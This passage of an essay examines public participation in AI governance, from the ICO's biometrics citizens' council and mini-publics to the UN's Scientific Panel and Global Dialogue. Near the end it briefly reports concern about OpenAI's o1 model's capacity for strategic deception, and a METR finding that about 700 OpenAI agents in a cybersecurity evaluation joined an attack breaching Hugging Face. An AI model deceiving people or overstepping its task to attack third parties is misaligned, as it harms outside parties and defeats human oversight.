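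Around the time of the final guidance, the regulator did order Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial and fingerprint recognition to check staff attendance, as Slaughter and May's *Who’s who ICO clarifies rules for biometric recognition* (2024) reports. Nothing links the order to the council.

On the IAP2 spectrum, the reconvening falls somewhere between consulting and involving. Members commented on plans officials had already made, the late timing that Field Reid and colleagues criticise, but they had also shaped the discussion two years earlier and could question the regulator about how it had used their advice. Most people get less than this from a public consultation. It still fell short of embedding, because the ICO chose to invite them and had no duty to do so again. *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition* (Werner, 2024, later updated) reports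 that the guidance was under review by February 2026, following a new data law. The review is an obvious opportunity for the ICO to invite the members back.

### Why would companies listen?

Unlike regulators, technology companies have no public mandate. The hosts of defn asked Colom how anyone could make these companies accept that they answer to people other than shareholders and investors. One host doubted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would respect a democratic process that got in his way. Colom replied that there was no single solution and listed several methods, which differ greatly in how far they can bind a company.

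Procurement is the firmest way to require participation. A local authority can refuse to buy a system unless the developer has put it through public participation and testing, and a court can enforce that requirement once it is in a contract. But the requirement binds only companies that want the contract. A council has real leverage over a small firm that sells welfare software to councils, and very little over the developer of a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of other users. Someone at the council also has to check that the participation was more than a tick-box exercise, or developers will meet the requirement with token consultation.

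Workers can apply pressure without waiting for a law. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. Such pressure can work quickly, but it lasts only as long as employees are willing and able to keep it up.

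Workplace democracy would make workers' influence permanent. Colom mentioned Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain who proposes that companies have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, with major decisions needing a majority in both. This would bind a company completely if the law required it, but no country has adopted the full model. Germany goes part of the way. Workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of its largest companies, though shareholders can usually prevail in a tie. Even the full model would give power to a company's employees but not to others affected by its software, such as people denied a loan.

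The Partnership on AI guidelines, which Colom helped to draw up, address the wider public. She described them as "not radical" tools for building participation into design. They are voluntary, so a company that ignores them risks only some embarrassment. Colom admitted that hoping to persuade companies of the benefits of including people might sound naive.

Groves's interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts on participation give some support to that worry. Staff who used participatory methods believed in them but used them only occasionally. They lacked time and money, their managers had other incentives, and they often worked apart from the teams that built the products. Commercial secrecy also limited what they could tell participants. In 2022 and 2023, while leading companies talked of "democratising" AI, Meta and Microsoft disbanded teams that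 worked on responsible innovation and ethics. Twelve interviews cannot describe a whole industry, and the labs have changed a great deal since, but the incentives Groves describes do not depend on the state of the technology.

She also points out that participation works best when people can discuss a specific use, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer cannot easily say whom it affects or what to ask them, and better incentives would not remove this difficulty. Colom's procurement clauses partly avoid this problem, because a public body buys a system for a particular purpose.

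### Mini-publics and mass politics

Some democratic theorists doubt that any of these improvements would make mini-publics a good route to democracy. They argue that ordinary people gain power over governments and companies by organising in large numbers, through unions, parties and social movements. In a mini-public, by contrast, a few dozen people are separated from the groups they belong to, meet as equals for a few weekends and then have no means of enforcing what they agreed. The institution that convenes it usually picks the question and can then present the result as the voice of the people. The philosopher Cristina Lafont adds, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), that citizens who did not take part have no good reason to defer to the few who did.

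The objection is awkward for Colom because it accepts much of her critique of tokenism and applies it to her preferred remedy. She has a partial reply. Field Reid and colleagues suggest linking mini-publics to other events, so that civil society organisations and people who are unlikely to attend an assembly can also take part. In the defn interview, Colom counted workers' mobilisation among the ways to influence companies and said that democracy should extend to how organisations make decisions. She therefore sees a role for both unions and assemblies and is not using one to replace the other.

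Ireland is the best evidence that campaigns and citizens' assemblies can work together. Campaigners had organised for decades against the country's abortion ban before the whole electorate voted to remove it. The assembly gave politicians a detailed proposal and some evidence that ordinary people, after hearing both sides, would accept a change that many in parliament had thought too risky. Without the campaign, the assembly's report might well have been ignored. The review cites a study of the episode by Farrell and colleagues, *When Mini-Publics and Maxi-Publics Coincide*.

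This answers the charge that mini-publics must crowd out mass politics, but it also implies that they depend on it. Inviting civil society to an assembly gives it no power over the government that convened it. The members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council faced this limit when they asked for new legislation. They had no organisation of their own and no voters behind them, so they had to rely on a research institute to make the case to Parliament.

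## Whose voices are missing from debates on AI risk and safety

Colom and her co-authors object that officials, companies and technical experts discuss the dangers of AI without the people most exposed to them, and that "safety" has therefore been defined too narrowly. Either objection could be right without the other. For example, a group of engineers could choose to spend a summit on welfare algorithms, and a citizens' assembly could decide that the worst danger was a model nobody could switch off.

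### What "safety" covers

Field Reid and colleagues point out that "safety", the theme of the Bletchley summit, has no agreed definition. They argue that people's experience of AI can show what the word should include and where official priorities such as national security differ from the public's main concerns.

They draw on Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, an Ada Lovelace Institute article that sorts the harms of AI into four kinds. (This is Matt Davies, not the Tim Davies who writes with Colom.)

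- Accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or hiring software that discriminates
- Misuse, such as someone generating misinformation
- Supply chain harms, such as poor working conditions and environmental damage
- Structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies

They ask, "safety for whom, and from what?" Deepfake pornography mostly harms women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly harm low-income workers in the global south. If few people from either group are in a meeting, the participants could rank both problems low without intending to. They add that a definition based on extreme risks would exclude every AI system that existed in 2023 from international rules, even though old systems can cause unexpected harm in a new setting.

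This is a plausible account of how inviting a narrow group of people produces a narrow agenda. But the 2023 review can't show that the public's priorities differ from those of officials because, as Field Reid and colleagues acknowledge, researchers did not necessarily ask people about safety. They asked about cancer scans, smart speakers and welfare checks. The answers show that people care about everyday harms, but researchers would have to ask about catastrophes as well to find out which matter more to them.

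### Who is missing from the evidence

The review reports gaps in research on minoritised ethnic groups, young people, people subject to particular uses of AI and countries outside the English-speaking West. Its own evidence has the same gaps, and Field Reid and colleagues say a mostly British institute may struggle to find and analyse research from elsewhere.

The gaps matter because views differ between groups. In the 2023 British survey, people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than older people to think the companies developing AI should be responsible for its safety. In American polling cited in the review, Asian, Black and Hispanic workers worried more than white workers about losing their jobs to AI.

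A large national survey can hide such differences. In a sample of 4,010, a group that makes up 3% of the population would contribute about 120 people. The margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way for the whole sample, but about 9 for those 120. If 80% of the group objected to some use of AI and 40% of everyone else did, the national figure would be 41%, and readers couldn't tell from it that the group held a different view. Weighting doesn't help, because it corrects the group's share of the total but adds no information about its members. Researchers can recruit extra people from small groups, as the survey's second wave did, but it is harder to find enough people whom a fraud-detection system has wrongly flagged, and recruiting more British respondents wouldn't show what people in Kenya think.

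Colom tried to bring some of the missing perspectives into her keynote. She told defn that she had quoted Keoni Mahelona, chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses AI to help revive the Māori language under community ownership. Mahelona calls data "the last frontier of colonization". She also described a talk by academics from several African countries about ubuntu, a philosophy that sees people as formed by their relations with others. The academics feared that AI threatens this view by encouraging people to deal with technology alone, but thought that ubuntu could also guide how societies design and regulate AI. These ideas would have widened the discussion at Bletchley, but they come from a technology executive and a group of academics. Colom called the working conditions of Kenyan data labellers unacceptable, but her account does not include the labellers'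 own views.

### "Making good": 47 people in three cities

A later Ada Lovelace Institute project, reported in *Making good* (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025), sought out people whom AI research usually misses. It worked with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, in south London. The institute hired two local "community researchers" in each place, who helped design the project, recruited participants through their own networks and took part in the analysis. Applicants could say whether they had experienced exclusion related to poverty, disability, ethnicity, citizenship, or gender or sexual identity, or belonged to a community that people in power did not listen to. About a quarter of participants had a disability and a third had experienced poverty.

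The workshops ran in late 2024 and began by asking participants what "public good" meant to them, so that they could reject AI if it didn't fit. Participants held discussions, made collages, gave interviews and posted examples of AI they had noticed in daily life. In March 2025 the researchers took their conclusions back to participants and developed them into four expectations. AI should be fair and centred on people, care for human and community needs, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective.

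Those expectations are too general to settle many disputes, and the participants' specific views are more useful. They accepted that AI mattered to the economy but doubted that programmes would do much good if they treated social problems as technical ones. Some described AI as a new colonialism or a means of control. Others were enthusiastic, especially people with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who said emails that once took them a day now took minutes. So excluded groups can report benefits from AI as well as harms.

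O'Keeffe and colleagues don't claim that the group was representative. They struggled to recruit men from poorer backgrounds, and most participants were between 25 and 54, so the project did little to fill the gap on young people. Recruiting through charities and local campaigns also probably favoured the civic-minded, which may be one reason why participants in all three places valued helping others so highly. The project did include some people whom national surveys seldom reach, such as recent migrants waiting for a decision on their right to settle, though its findings don't show how common their views are.

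### Would a wider public change the agenda?

When defn's hosts asked Colom what people should think of when they hear "AI", she replied, "forget about robots and sci-fi". She agreed that these were "a part of it" but said the real harms were the environmental and social ones she had described in her keynote. She had focused on those to counter stories about AI that, in her view, served powerful interests.

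*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worry about extreme risk is therefore not confined to engineers and company founders. But the figure doesn't show how people rank this worry against others, and someone who is somewhat concerned about extinction may be far more concerned about paying the rent. Americans are also among the people researchers have surveyed most about AI, so their answers reveal little about the groups missing from the evidence.

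Smaller groups that could raise their own concerns give better clues. The People's Panel on AI worried about both social media and weapons of mass destruction. Although the workshops in *Making good* were about the public good, many participants brought up news stories about the potential of OpenAI's o1 model for strategic deception. After the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026, five civil society coalitions published recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted governments to look beyond technical safety and require social audits and gender impact assessments. They also called for bans or moratoria on AI that enables lethal force or makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats meaningfully worse.

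None of these groups represents a population, and campaigners are not the public. But all three added everyday harms to their concerns while keeping the extreme ones. People who don't mention catastrophe may not have had time to consider it. In Tech Policy Press' *The world doesn't need another UN AI declaration. It needs architecture*, a commentator writes that policymakers in their region are busy trying to keep pace with foreign technology and have "barely moved the needle" on discussing catastrophic risk.

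The line between present harms and science fiction has also become less clear. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack fits well within the four-part scheme from 2023, which counts AI "acting in unanticipated ways" as an accident. It is harder to reconcile with Colom's advice to forget about sci-fi or with Davies and Birtwistle's description of extreme risks as "speculative", although both predate the attack by well over a year.

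Covering more dangers leaves a regulator with a fixed budget fewer staff for each. Davies and Birtwistle say that governments need not choose between risks, because testing before release, holding developers to account and involving the public would help with many kinds. That is true of these general measures, but testing whether a model can help to make a weapon takes different skills from testing whether hiring software discriminates, so the regulator still has to divide its staff between them. How to weigh protection from a rare disaster against protection from a common injustice is partly a question of values. Colom has a stronger case for giving the public a say in that choice than for assuming she knows what they would choose.

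### Proposals for the United Nations

In their October 2025 article, Davies and Colom apply the complaint about missing voices to two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which resembles the annual climate summits (COPs), is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

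The UN includes governments that other forums leave out. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation says in Devex's *Mind the AI gap* that more than 100 countries have no place in forums such as the G7 and G20, where members discuss AI. When the Dialogue opened, the UN secretary-general António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Davies and Colom want citizens included too, since a government may know little about how its farmers, patients or data workers experience AI.

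They propose that the Panel study the social and environmental effects of AI and public attitudes to it, and include members with the expertise to do so. It could invite research, track well-supported findings and encourage research where none exists. They cite a review from the Public Voices in AI project of more than 320 pieces of evidence on public perceptions. The review found that the evidence was of mixed quality and had gaps on marginalised groups. This reform would need fairly few resources, because much of the research already exists and mainly needs sifting.

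Davies and Colom's proposal for the Dialogue is more ambitious. They want citizens to have a permanent way to take part in its meetings. The options include local discussions around the world that feed into the Dialogue, a panel of citizens to review its proceedings, and citizen rapporteurs at the meetings. They think technology companies could help pay for this but warn of co-option. This is a real risk, because a company can fund a discussion of how AI agents should behave without asking whether it should release them.

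Davies and Colom call for a move from "performative consultations to shared decision-making", but the Dialogue makes few decisions that citizens could share in. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, its purpose is to exchange good practice, foster common approaches and help AI governance reflect every country's priorities. Citizens could influence what governments discuss there, but national governments and the European Union would keep the power to regulate AI.

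They conclude from 30 years of climate talks that summits may fail to bring change unless people with direct experience of the problem help shape the response. They offer little evidence for this. Disputes over money and fossil fuels explain much of the slow progress on climate, and governments would have had those disputes even if citizens had taken part.

### The Global Assembly on climate

In 2021 the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought together about 100 people from around the world, chosen by lottery. They met online, with interpreters and local hosts, and addressed a declaration to COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Colom told defn that people were discussing a similar assembly on data and AI, and Field Reid and colleagues also suggest the Global Assembly as a model.

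The assembly showed that organisers can overcome language barriers, distance and poor internet connections. A lottery based on where people live also corrects the Western bias of AI research almost automatically, because most people live in Asia and Africa. The lottery does less for minorities within countries, because each of the 100 members stood for about 80 million people. At that ratio, a proportional draw would give India about 18 seats and the UK one at most.

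The Global Assembly had little political effect. The demands in its own summary include teaching about climate change in schools and supporting poorer countries and people through a gradual energy transition, which few governments would oppose in principle. In an independent evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato and colleagues (2023) judged that the assembly had become a "potential player" in climate governance, but had also shown how hard it was to influence institutions. Field Reid and colleagues conclude that such an assembly needs a connection to decision-making bodies.

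Campaigners have since tried to build that connection through a "citizens' track", a standing link between public deliberation and the official talks. Supporters launched one for climate at COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, and Davies (2026) took it as a model for AI in *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. A newer global assembly, on climate and food security, had finished its transnational sessions by March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026).

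### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Far more countries attended than at Bletchley, and the agenda was far broader. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw governments converging: AI's promise for development weighed against its risks, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of these is about preventing a catastrophe, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's themes. This fits the idea that attendance shapes the agenda, but the UN's development mandate would have steered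 the discussion in the same direction whoever attended.

Ordinary citizens had no place of their own in the Dialogue. The United Nations lists the participants as governments, companies, civil society, academia and the technical community. The five civil society coalitions reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that non-governmental participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They also asked the UN to help people from the global south get visas. Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, which helped organise the Citizens' Track events, said the forum "still left industry and citizens outside the room".

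The Citizens' Track campaign launched its white paper in the city on 7 July. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, summarises the white paper, which he wrote with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson. Colom did not co-write it, but the Citizens' Track on AI lists The Data Tank among its supporters. The white paper asks the leaders of AI forums to create "docking points", occasions to consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. It also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to the UN.

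The campaign also published a case book of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI and showed it at a trade exhibition that week. Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) reports that the team spoke to many people who were new to the subject, but few had any power over the UN process. Most visitors did not understand the term "Citizens' Track" at first, and a few thought the stand was selling governments an AI tool to track people's citizenship status.

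Davies and Colom's proposal for the Scientific Panel has fared somewhat better than their one for the Dialogue. The civil society coalitions cite the Panel's warnings that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality and that liability laws may not hold companies to account, so its work covers social effects. But the UN does not mention public attitudes in its short description of the Panel's role.

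The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into it, but at the end of July 2026 the next steps had no dedicated budget, as Davies admitted in his notes for Connected by Data (2026). In September its organisers began workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. In *Making good*, participants in Belfast who wrote letters to politicians addressed local representatives rather than the British government or Europe, which suggests that local meetings may suit people better than a distant forum. The campaign still needs the Dialogue's new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to commit to hearing the results. Otherwise, the assemblies could end as the climate assembly did in 2021, with demands that no government had to answer.
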